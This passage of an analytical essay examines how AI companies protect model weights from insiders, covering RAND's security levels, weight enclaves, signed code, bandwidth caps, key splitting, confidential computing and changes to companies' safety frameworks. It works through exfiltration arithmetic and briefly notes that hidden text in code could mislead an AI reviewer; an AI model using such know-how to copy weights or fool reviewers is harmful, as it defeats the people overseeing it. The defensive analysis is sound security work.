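- **How many people can reach the weights.** The count should separate people who can only send questions to a model, people who can fine-tune it and people who can get at the files. It should include the weights of retired models that are still highly capable.
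- **Whether one person can copy them alone.** The system might refuse to start a copy until a second person approves, or the company might merely ask staff to get approval.
- **Who can remove the protection.** This includes anyone in the position of the engineer or the chief executive in the examples above.
- **What happened when someone tried.** The proposal calls for tests that imitate a malicious insider, including one with help from a foreign intelligence service. A failed attempt by skilled testers is much better evidence than a description of the defences.
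- **Who can read users' conversations.** A company should test whether an employee can open a named person's account without a second person's approval, because the answer may be quite different from the answer for weights.

These facts would usually show that the premise is true for only some employees. If 2,000 employees use a model and 20 of them could copy it without help, the premise is true only for those 20, and the company's security against insiders depends mostly on them.

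Outsiders may not see the evidence. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends sending most of it confidentially to regulators, since a malicious insider could exploit a detailed description of the defences. That is a good reason to keep the details secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of people who can copy the weights, because that number would be of little use to a thief.

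## Limits on copying model weights

Few people at an AI company need their own copy of the weights, and the files are huge. Two published, voluntary plans use these facts to limit copying: a scale of five security levels from the research institute RAND, and a draft standard for the highest level.

### RAND's five security levels

For its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Its researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the strongest attackers that a system could probably stop. The report lists the minimum measures needed for each level, in addition to those for the levels below it.

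| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | Examples of new measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | Storage only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
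| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

SL3 is the first security level that requires protection against malicious insiders. A company can therefore truthfully claim to have reached SL2 even if a disgruntled employee could steal the model. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

At SL3, RAND also recommends turning policy-based limits into technically enforced ones wherever feasible. It gives the example of millions of emails meant for the US military that went to addresses in Mali because people typed .ml instead of .mil. Unlike reminders to type carefully, software that blocks the wrong address prevents this mistake.

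At SL3 nobody can simply open the weight files, so RAND suggests three ways to let researchers work with them. The company can offer researchers a few approved functions, such as sending text to the model and getting text back. It can let them run any code on a server that releases very little data. Or it can put the computer in a room with no network connection and ban electronic devices, so that people can take out only what they remember or write down.

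The approved functions need careful review, because even a function that returns a single weight would let anyone who could call it often enough copy the whole model.

RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the server with limited output, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. Its experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

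The levels summarise expert judgement rather than tests of real systems. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

### The weight enclave

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from several of those companies contributed to its draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips, and leaves many ordinary measures for later.

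The draft describes an outer network, with no connection to the internet, where staff do most of their research. Inside that network are the weight enclaves, which hold the protected models. A researcher's question goes into the enclave, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Training, fine-tuning, and research on the model's internal workings also happen inside the enclave because they need direct access to the weights.

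The enclave would also need physical protection, since a network boundary can't stop someone from carrying out a drive. The draft requires people to enter through a pair of interlocking doors and at least two authorised people to be present at all times, and it bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. The NSA's similar two-person rule for its machine rooms was only partly effective.

A network with no internet connection cannot serve the public. The draft is mainly for a company whose most valuable model does AI research internally, and it does not show how to run a popular chatbot at SL5. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether a company could keep running a model for users at all at that level.

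### Interactive coding and signed code

AI researchers often work interactively, typing a few lines of code, running them, and looking at the result before typing more. Thiergart and colleagues would ban this inside a weight enclave because each new line is in effect an unchecked program with direct access to the weights.

Researchers would instead write the program outside the enclave and submit it for testing. If it passed, an authorized approver would add a digital signature, which the approver's computer creates from the program and a secret key. The chips that run the model can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the program since approval.

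The chips themselves must make this check, because an administrator of the ordinary computer that controls them might be able to turn off a check made there. The draft calls for chips that reject unsigned code even when an attacker has full control of that computer. Chips on sale in March 2026 did not fully meet the draft's requirements, and chip makers need years to add such features. Confidential computing, a related technology that keeps data hidden from a machine's operator, also has gaps.

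A signed program can still be unsafe, because a valid signature proves only that the holder of the key approved it. A reviewer can miss something, and several programs that are harmless on their own can leak data when run in a particular order. To prevent such leaks, Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip check the order of the programs, or combining them into larger blocks that reviewers approve as a whole. They do not yet know whether either approach would be practical for training and research. They also warn that attackers could hide text in a program to mislead an AI model that reviews it, which matters more as companies use AI for more of their code review.

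The ban on unapproved code does not restrain an engineer who can both write a program and sign it. RAND's SL3 measures require at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, with no "force submit" option that bypasses the second approval.

Limits on copying weights could hinder research considerably. A researcher might try 20 small variations of an experiment in a day. If each one depends on the result of the last and takes a day to approve, the same work takes about a month. Research on what happens inside a model would be affected most, because much of it needs the weights. RAND notes that popular software for this research gives users full access to the weights, so companies would have to replace or rewrite it.

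To reduce the delay, the draft lets researchers run unreviewed code quickly in the outer network, on confined machines that cannot reach the weights. They can also use less sensitive models there. A company could also approve one flexible tool, such as a program that records activity in any part of the model the researcher chooses. But the more a tool can do, the harder it is to be sure that nobody can use it to copy the weights.

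### The bandwidth cap

A bandwidth cap limits how much data can leave a data centre, whatever the data contains. It therefore doesn't depend on detecting theft, which software can fail to do. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The draft standard calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that it works even if nobody notices the attempt.

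The protection depends on the size of the model and the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at 2 bytes (16 bits) each, fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit (one billion bits) per second, 185 days at 1 megabit (one million bits) per second, and about 5 years at 100 kilobits per second.

A thief may not need all 16 bits of each weight. Models still work fairly well when engineers round the weights to 4 bits, which cuts each copying time to a quarter. Further reductions may be possible, and a thief might want only part of the model. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the full files.

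| Speed of the connection | Full size (2 terabytes) | 4 bits per parameter (0.5 terabytes) | RAND's tenfold margin (0.2 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 19 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 1.3 years | 185 days |

Even a tenfold margin may be too small. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reported in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that they shrank a small model 16-fold with little loss of accuracy. A larger model lost more accuracy at milder compression, but they spent less effort on restoring its accuracy, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the biggest models. A cautious company would choose a cap that still works if the biggest models can be compressed just as much.

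The cap also gives the defenders time to notice a theft. If the company had, for example, a 1 percent chance each day of detecting the copying, a thief would have about a 16 percent chance (0.99^185) of going unnoticed for 185 days, but about an 83 percent chance of going unnoticed for 19 days. A cap that looks strong at the model's full size may therefore leave little time for detection if the model compresses well.

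Other controls can make detection more likely. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining limits on outgoing data, which it says Anthropic uses, with checks that the outputs came from the model. It also suggests letting a message leave only in response to an incoming request.

### How much useful work fits under the cap

A bandwidth cap can stop the theft of model weights without disrupting normal use, because text takes up very little space. Models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 4 bytes per token, a connection of 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, far more than a person could read.

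Better encoding would almost double the figure, since Rinberg and colleagues count about 17 bits per token before compression. They then compressed chatbot conversations to about a tenth of that size by using a language model to predict the next token. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, so a company that compresses its model's answers can set a lower cap and still let the same amount of text through.

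They also tried a much more extreme method, in which a small model writes an answer, asks a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and revises the answer using only the ten bits it gets back. On easier tests, this fixed 23 to 72 percent of the answers that the small model had got wrong and a stronger one had got right, compared with 7 to 38 percent on harder tests.

These results are less impressive than they look. On the easier tests, the small model did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from checking its work. The stronger model could also see the correct solution while answering, which it could not do in real use. Nobody has shown that ten bits would be enough for open-ended work such as writing a report.

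RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limits on output. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind.

Suppose each user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 240,000 bits, the figure Brown and colleagues use. A cap of 1 megabit per second would serve 360,000 people, more than enough for a company's own staff. A public service with 100 million such users would send out about 3 terabytes a day, which is more than the entire model in the example. A cap high enough for that service would do little to protect the weights, unless the company compressed the text heavily or kept its most sensitive models off the service. Video would require a much higher cap, since half an hour of it takes nearly 40,000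 times as much data as ten pages of text.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need. They suggest processing results inside the enclave first, for example by removing the model's written reasoning and sending out only the final answer.

The draft gives no figure for the cap, and RAND's examples show how hard it is to choose one. RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the weights per year, or 20 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte model. It also suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each of perhaps 50 researcher accounts. If all 50 used their full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, or 30 percent of the weights. A company also has to add up the output from every enclave that holds the same model, because a thief could take different parts from different enclaves.

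### Distributed training, and secrets too small for the cap

The cap could make it very difficult to train one model in several places. When groups of chips train a model together, they regularly exchange the weight changes that each group has computed. One full set of changes is about as large as the model. At 1 megabit per second, a single exchange between two enclaves would take 185 days, and training can involve many thousands of exchanges.

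The draft also forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could work separately and exchange drives once a day. They do not claim this would work as well as current methods, and they ask for better ideas. Until someone finds one, a company would have to fit its largest training runs into one facility or give up part of the protection.

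The drives are also an official way around the cap. A box of them can carry the whole model out of the building in minutes, so the cap is only as effective as the procedure for approving shipments.

A cap also does not protect a company's knowledge of how to build models. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a few lines of code can reveal a valuable technique. A cap that delays the theft of the weights by five years would let those lines through in less than a second. To protect these techniques, companies have to limit how many people know them, which makes it harder for researchers to learn from one another.

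### Splitting a key among several people

Encrypted weights are useless to anyone without the key, so a company can require dual authorisation to unlock them. The draft applies dual authorisation mainly to operations on the weights and on the keys that protect them. For operations on the weights, at least one person involved must be a custodian, someone who has passed the strictest vetting.

The simplest way to enforce two-person approval is a system that holds each request until a second person agrees. But an administrator who controls the system may be able to skip that step. The alternative is to split the decryption key among several people so that no one can unlock the weights alone.

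The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses a curve. For a 3-of-5 split, the computer treats the key as a number, *s*, and picks two other numbers, *a* and *b*, at random. Together they define the curve

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

Each of the five holders receives one point on the curve, from f(1) to f(5). Any three points determine the curve, and its value at x = 0 is the key. Two points are not enough, because for every possible key there is a curve of this kind that passes through both.

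For example, if the key is 7, *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, the holders get 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The first three can recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a special form of arithmetic, so that two holders learn nothing about the key.

Suppose a thief has a 5 percent chance of corrupting each of five key holders, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so the chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95². Adding the small chances of four or five gives about 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single key holder.

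Requiring more parts makes theft harder but also makes the company more likely to lock itself out. The table assumes that each holder also has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable or losing their part.

| Parts needed | Chance that corrupt holders can unlock the weights | Chance that too few holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
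| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

The low theft probabilities assume that each holder is compromised independently. If all five holders report to one manager and would follow that manager's orders, a thief only has to corrupt the manager. If the chance of that is also 5 percent, the total risk rises from 0.12 percent to about 5.1 percent, and the split achieves almost nothing. The same happens if all five keep their parts on the same type of device and that device has a security flaw.

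The company can restore some independence through its choice of holders. In a 3-of-5 split, no manager, including the chief executive, should be able to command more than two of the five holders.

A split key mainly protects stored copies of the weights. The weights are decrypted while the model runs, which may be all day, so the other limits have to protect them during that time. If the key holders combine their parts on one computer, whoever controls that computer may be able to keep the whole key.

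Emergencies are the hardest case for dual authorisation. Under the US government's catalogue of security controls, on which the draft builds, organisations should consider the risk of requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response. If a model is doing something dangerous at 3 a.m., waiting for a second person to approve a response could be a serious mistake.

A sensible compromise is to let one person stop the model but require several people to copy or restart it. A malicious insider could then cause expensive delays by shutting it down, but the company can reverse a shutdown, unlike a theft of the weights.

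Equipment failures are harder to deal with. At SL5, RAND would forbid staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault. It would also forbid any backup method for recovering a lost key. If three of the five holders lost their parts of the key, the company could never open that copy of the model again.

### Who can switch these limits off

The four questions from earlier, about whether the forbidden action fails and who can change the limit, give different answers for each mechanism.

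| Mechanism | Does the forbidden action fail? | Who can switch the limit off? | Does that leave a trace? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Yes, unless there is another route to the weights or a forgotten copy | People who can rewire the network or authorise copies elsewhere | Yes, if entry records and the second person in the room are reliable | Yes, by inspecting the site |
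| Ban on interactive coding | Yes, if no approved program works as a coding tool | People who control the list of approved software | Yes, if the system records changes to the list | Yes, by trying to run new code |
| Signed code | Yes for unsigned code, no for harmful code with a valid signature | Holders of the signing key | Yes, if administrators cannot edit the log | Partly, through attestation |
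| Bandwidth cap | Yes for fast copying, no for slow copying | People who can adjust or replace the device | Yes, if someone else measures the traffic | Yes, by testing the connection |
| Split key | Yes, if too few holders take part and the copy is encrypted | Enough holders together, or anyone who can command them | Only if the system records each use of the key | Partly, and an outsider could hold a part |

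The draft might not let outsiders check whether a company complies. The company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify that a building met the physical requirements, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance. One reason for doubt is that the NSA told Congress that measures were complete when auditors later found they were not. The draft requires companies to test whether data can get out, but lets them decide how often.

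### What remains a matter of policy

Vetting is entirely policy-based, since a background check cannot prevent someone from copying the weights. The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a detailed disclosure form, and the company also interviews candidates for the two highest levels and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. In the key-splitting example, good vetting might reduce the 5 percent chance that a holder is corrupt, but it would not stop a corrupt holder.

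Private companies also cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues say government help may be necessary. Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens and would be impossible to replace.

Approving code is also a policy-based limit, because hardware can check a program's signature but not whether the reviewer was right to sign it. A reviewer under pressure to keep a project on schedule may sign a program after a quick look, and the chips will still run it.

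The company also decides which models need SL5 protection, because the draft covers only those that pass a capability threshold the company has chosen. If managers set the threshold too high, or decide that a new model falls just below it, the weights could stay outside the enclave, where none of these limits would apply.

The cap is probably the easiest limit to weaken gradually, because raising it immediately gives researchers faster results and lets more people use the model. Even an increase that may seem small, from 1 to 10 megabits per second, cuts the time to copy the 4-bit version from 46 days to less than five. A company can guard against this by installing equipment that physically cannot run faster than the cap. To raise the limit, two people would then have to enter a locked room and replace the device, whereas without such equipment one administrator might only have to change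 a setting.

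## Hardware meant to keep out the machine's own operator

Encryption on disk does not protect model weights while the model is running, because whoever administers the machine can normally read its memory, including the weights and a user's question. A cloud company that rents computers to an AI company could in principle read both.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area, often called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts whatever that area keeps in ordinary memory. Even the operating system can't read that data, and the usual tools for watching a running program don't work inside the area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to using the technology for AI, says the protection is built into hardware because an administrator could bypass a software-only version.

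### How a machine proves what it is running

Encrypted memory is little use if the program inside the protected area sends its data to a thief. Before handing anything over, the owner of the data needs evidence of what code is running on a machine in somebody else's building. Attestation provides that evidence. Suppose an AI company wants to run its model on a rented server:

1. The company puts the weights on the server in encrypted form. It leaves the decryption key with a separate key service, along with a list of approved programs. The list identifies each program by its hash, a short number calculated from the code. Changing even one character of the code produces a different hash.
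2. When the server starts, the hardware calculates hashes of the code it loads, from the start-up software to the program that will run the model. Engineers call this measurement.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key can unlock it, and the private key never leaves the protected area.
4. The hardware puts the measurements and the public key into a report and signs it with a secret key of its own.
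5. The key service checks the report. If the report passes, the service locks the weights' decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it to the server.
6. The program unlocks the key, decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering questions.

The check in step 5 has three parts, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026). The signature must trace back to the chip maker, the measurements must match the approved ones, and the report must contain a random number that the checker has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report from an uncompromised machine. A user's phone can run the same checks before it sends a question.

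Attestation, like a signature on a program, does not show that the code is safe. Bicakci writes that in research funding, attestation could prove that an agency scored a grant proposal with the model it had declared, but not that the score was fair.

### What an administrator would see

A cloud administrator who copies the server's memory or disks should get only encrypted data. So should an agency that has taken control of the host computer or ordered the cloud company to copy its contents. The chip maker NVIDIA writes in its *Architecture Summary* that the host "can run the service, but it cannot read the model". Jack Teixeira's unit lacked this separation between running a system and reading its contents. The limit is technically enforced even for administrators, who can get around most of the other limits described so far.

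The administrator can still switch the machine off. The hardware also protects only the copy inside it, so someone could still steal the weights from a badly guarded backup elsewhere. The protection doesn't cover an approved program that itself writes users' questions to a log, according to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*.

The key service is another weak point. What matters is no longer who knows the key but which programs may receive it, and therefore who can edit the list. Anyone with that power can "technically decrypt" the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn. They compare three places to put the service:

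- The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient. But the cloud company could bypass the rules, and a thief who took over the AI company's administrator account could rewrite them.
- A machine that the AI company owns avoids most of that risk, but a secure key service is hard to build.
- If the key service runs inside the protected area, the key never leaves it. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this.

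The company also has to update the list when it finds a security flaw in an approved program. If it doesn't remove the flawed version, that version will still pass the check.

For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the company that owns the model might have no direct access to the weights. It could train the model inside a protected area from the start, or destroy every unencrypted copy afterwards. This would be a strong defence against insiders. But the document describes a design and is not evidence of how Anthropic protects its own weights. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on a rival system, points out that the design came without a deployable implementation.

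### Apple's public log of approved code

Apple has run a system of this kind since 2024. When an Apple Intelligence request is too demanding for an iPhone, the phone sends it to special servers. Apple promises in *Private Cloud Compute* that nobody except the user can see the data, "not even Apple staff". These servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging tool. Only a fixed set of performance and error measurements can leave a server. The server deletes each request after answering it, and every restart makes anything left on its disk unreadable.

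Apple also keeps a public log with the hash of every version of the server software, and nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence. Before sending a request, the phone encrypts it so that only servers whose attested code matches an entry in the log can read it. Phones would therefore not send data to an altered version unless Apple logged it, in which case anyone could see the new entry.

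Outsiders can tell that the code has changed more easily than they can find out what the change does. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, so an altered version could run for almost three months before outsiders could examine it. Most of what Apple publishes is compiled code, which is much harder to read than source code. Apple does give researchers tools for studying it, including a simulated server that runs on a Mac, and pays rewards for finding flaws.

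Another part of the design makes it difficult to single out one person. An outside company relays the requests and hides the internet address each one came from, and a single-use token shows that a request comes from a genuine user without identifying that user. The system that assigns requests to servers therefore can't send a particular person's requests to a server that an attacker controls. Only a few of the servers can read each request, so an attacker would have to compromise a large part of the system to be confident of catching one person's data, which would make detection more likely.

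In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it does not control the building. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a permanent ledger lists every piece of Google hardware involved. Attestation for parts that could leak users' data has to rest on hardware from at least two independent suppliers, so a signing key stolen from one supplier should not be enough to fake it. Apple still approves all the software. It said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

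### Google's version for Gemini

Google announced its own system in November 2025 to handle sensitive material such as private messages and the contents of a phone's screen. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes protected areas on AMD processors, used together with Google's own AI chips, which the company has hardened to give similar protection. Administrators cannot log in to see users' data, even in an emergency.

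Google's system differs from Apple's mainly in who checks the code. An iPhone compares the server's measurements with a public log. In Google's system, the phone checks that the server can use a particular secret key, which Google's internal systems allow only after checking the server's code themselves. Google publishes the hashes of its server programs before they handle any traffic, so outsiders can tell that a program has changed. But *OpenPcc* notes that the code is closed and that outsiders have no copy of the finished program to inspect, so they can't tell what it does. Google said in 2025 that later versions would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

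Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that a rogue administrator should not be able to get any user's data, even with the highest level of access to any number of servers. But Google "as a whole organization" could still expose the data by having its central authorisation system approve an altered server.

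The reviewers did not examine the AMD-based platform, which a large part of the system depends on. They found that traffic timing might reveal some users' identities under particular conditions, but rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that the number of people using the system at once would make it difficult to match a request to a person.

The reviewers thought Google would inevitably keep this power because it designs the chips that process the data. Homomorphic encryption is still far too slow for a modern AI model, as is splitting the work among several companies so that none sees all of it. The reviewers seem right that Google can't avoid having this power, but the company could make any use of it much easier to notice, as Apple has done with its log.

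### Whom the user still has to trust

Confidential computing lets users stop trusting a large number of administrators, but they still have to trust a few organisations almost completely.

The signatures on attestation reports depend on the chip maker's keys, so anyone who obtained those keys could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. A reader comment quoted by InfoQ (2025) suggested that a manufacturer might share this access, willingly or under compulsion. The maker also signs the chip's firmware, the built-in software that carries out the other protections. The draft standard for the highest security level requires AI chips to reject any firmware without the maker's signature, which stops thieves from installing their own firmware but doesn't stop the maker from doing so.

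Users also have to trust whoever wrote the approved program and whoever compiled it, since the compiled program may not match the source code that auditors read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that each party compile the same source code separately and compare the results, which would differ if one party had secretly added something. This works only if compiling the same code always produces identical output, which takes deliberate effort to arrange.

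Finally, users have to trust whoever can approve the next version. An update could make a safe program copy every message, and most people install updates without thinking about it. Apple both approves new versions and writes the phone software that determines which servers are trusted.

### Dependence on other chips, and physical attack

AI models run mostly on specialised chips such as NVIDIA's, which sit next to an ordinary main processor. In the draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor's protected area to isolate their memory and verify their code. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor could therefore expose a model running on an NVIDIA chip. The draft calls for AI chips that can shut out the main processor on their own. Researchers described such a design in 2024.

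This affects Apple too, because its new servers in Google's data centres use Blackwell chips, according to NVIDIA. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone. It also applies the same rules, including publication and the ban on administrator access, to the software outside the protected area. This should leave an attacker fewer ways to exploit a flaw in the processor.

Physical attack is a bigger problem. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models, which list the attacks a product is supposed to stop, leave it out. NVIDIA excludes it, along with side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes. In 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access to servers defeated several of the leading commercial protections.

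The exclusion matters because a data centre's operator has physical access to its machines, and an agency that seizes a server has physical access to that server. These products may keep out an operator who has only software access, but their makers promise much less against one who opens the case. It is too strong to say that an agency with a good laboratory "sees only encrypted data".

Apple does plan for physical attack. It takes detailed images of its servers' components during manufacturing, fits each server with a switch that detects tampering, and inspects the servers again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. It also assumes that a few attacks might succeed, and relies on the attacker being unable to choose whose data to capture.

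That last defence doesn't work for model weights. A captured server receives only a small share of users' requests, but each group of machines that runs a model holds all of its weights, so an attacker needs to capture only one group. To protect its weights, a company would have to combine confidential computing with guarded buildings, such as those planned for weight enclaves. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth among priorities in AI security. They ranked a new tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, which suggests that they did not consider today's chips sufficient.

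### Could a court order a company to sign altered code?

The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* claims that nobody can use a subpoena to obtain users' questions from systems like these. This is true of past questions if the system works as designed, because the company has kept nothing to hand over. It is less clearly true of future questions, because a government could try to make the company approve a new version that saves a copy of each one. Even a court order to keep data, which an ordinary company can obey by not deleting its files, would require new code here.

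In February 2016, a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing an iPhone's passcode. One of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, had used the phone, which would accept such software only with Apple's signature. Apple fought the order, and the Justice Department dropped the case the following month after getting into the phone another way. Meanwhile, a judge in a separate New York case had ruled that the 1789 law behind such orders did not give courts this power. Neither dispute reached an appeals court, so the question remains open. Section 702 directives can also compel a company's help, and no public ruling seems to settle whether that includes signing altered code.

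If such orders are lawful, the protection is technically enforced against the cloud administrator but policy-based against the government. The hardware will run whatever the company signs, and whether the company has to sign depends only on the law. The protection is also policy-based against the company's own managers, who could order the change without a court.

The public log doesn't prevent this, but it makes secrecy much harder. To obey an order, Apple would have to add the altered version to the log permanently and publish the code within 90 days. A court could forbid Apple to explain the new entry, but researchers could still examine it. They might miss the change, especially if it looked like an ordinary bug in one of many routine updates. Because the system can't pick out one person, the altered version would also collect questions from many people unconnected to the case, which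 a judge might be less willing to approve.

The government could instead demand a change to the phone's software, which Apple also signs, so that the phone no longer checked the log. An order aimed at one phone would avoid both the log and the problem of collecting from everybody, so it is probably the more tempting route.

As its reviewers described Google's system in 2025, an order might leave no public trace. Google's central authorisation system could approve an altered server, and a user's phone would accept it. Hiding users' internet addresses would then be the only protection against targeting one person. Such a change would be harder to hide if Google lets outsiders inspect the attestation evidence, as it has said it will.

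These measures offer little protection for model weights when the order goes to the company that owns them. The owner chooses which programs may receive the key, so it can approve one that exports the weights. The measures are much more useful against an order to the cloud company, which holds only encrypted files and has no key.

A company could reduce its own power by requiring a second signature on every update, from an organisation in another country that the same court could not compel. Apple requires two independent suppliers for the attestation of its most sensitive hardware, but it alone approves the software. A second signer would have to review each update carefully enough to notice a hidden change. It could also delay urgent security fixes, and if no court order ever comes, an extra week with an open flaw may leave users less safe.

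## What AI companies promise and who can change it

Weight enclaves are still mostly a plan. Companies' current practices are harder to establish, because nearly everything the public knows about them comes from documents the companies write themselves. The most important of these documents are safety frameworks, in which a company names the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and the precautions it will take if a model has them, including protecting the weights.

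A framework is a policy-based limit on the company that wrote it. No software stops managers from ignoring it, and they can usually rewrite it. So who must agree to a change matters as well as what the company promises.

### What three companies say about insiders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, maintains a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). They apply to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The security part of ASL-3 is meant to protect these models' weights against most attackers.

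In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable security controls, and all but one are technically enforced limits. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights. A bandwidth cap slows large transfers out of sensitive networks, and cloud settings stop anyone from saving the weights outside the company's own storage. Staff computers run only approved software, and users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The exception is central monitoring, a form of audit.

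These controls do much more than forbid copying. But Anthropic gave no figure for the cap, saying only that it makes theft slower and easier to detect. Anthropic also removed some details of the approval system from the public version for safety reasons.

OpenAI described similar measures in a 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. More than one person had to approve access to the storage that held research weights, and the research network could send data only to approved destinations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lists more general kinds of control, such as giving people no more access than their jobs require, and does not tie them to a level on RAND's scale.

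Google DeepMind does use RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends roughly SL2 for models that could greatly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 does not cover malicious insiders, so Google could meet its recommendation for a model that crossed only the biological weapons threshold even if an employee could steal that model.

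### Who has to approve a change

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose amendments to the policy. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the directors but cannot veto an amendment.

Anthropic's promise to give notice of policy changes has become slightly weaker. In March 2025 it said it would publish a new version of the policy before any change took effect. Under version 3.4 it may publish on the day the change takes effect, so the public might get no warning. Anthropic records each change in a public changelog, usually with reasons.

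Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal safety group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or their delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind says it expects to revise its framework as it learns more.

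None of the three companies needs an outsider's consent to change its framework. The NSA did need outside consent to change its rule on searches, at least for its phone records, because the surveillance court had set that rule. An AI company's framework is closer to the FBI's internal rules before Congress wrote some of them into law.

A company can also weaken a safeguard without changing its framework. Anthropic promises to keep to the precautions described in its risk reports "or track and report noteworthy changes", generally in the next report. Those reports come out every three to six months, so the company could raise its bandwidth cap now and still keep its promise by disclosing the change in the next one. It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

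### The 2025 change to Anthropic's insider standard

Until May 2025, Anthropic promised that ASL-3 security would deal with "most insider risk". A footnote in version 2.1 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service.

On 14 May, version 2.2 replaced that footnote. Anthropic now promised robust controls only against "basic" insider risk, from people with no access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who had lasting access to such systems, or could request it for a limited time, became a "sophisticated" insider and fell outside the standard, as did every insider working for a state.

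"Sophisticated" here refers to a person's access, not skill, so the standard would not cover theft by an administrator in Snowden's position, however simple the theft. The list of attackers the standard covered still included "internal employees", and readers could learn only from the footnote how many of them were excluded.

Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its updates page. The changelog gives three reasons:

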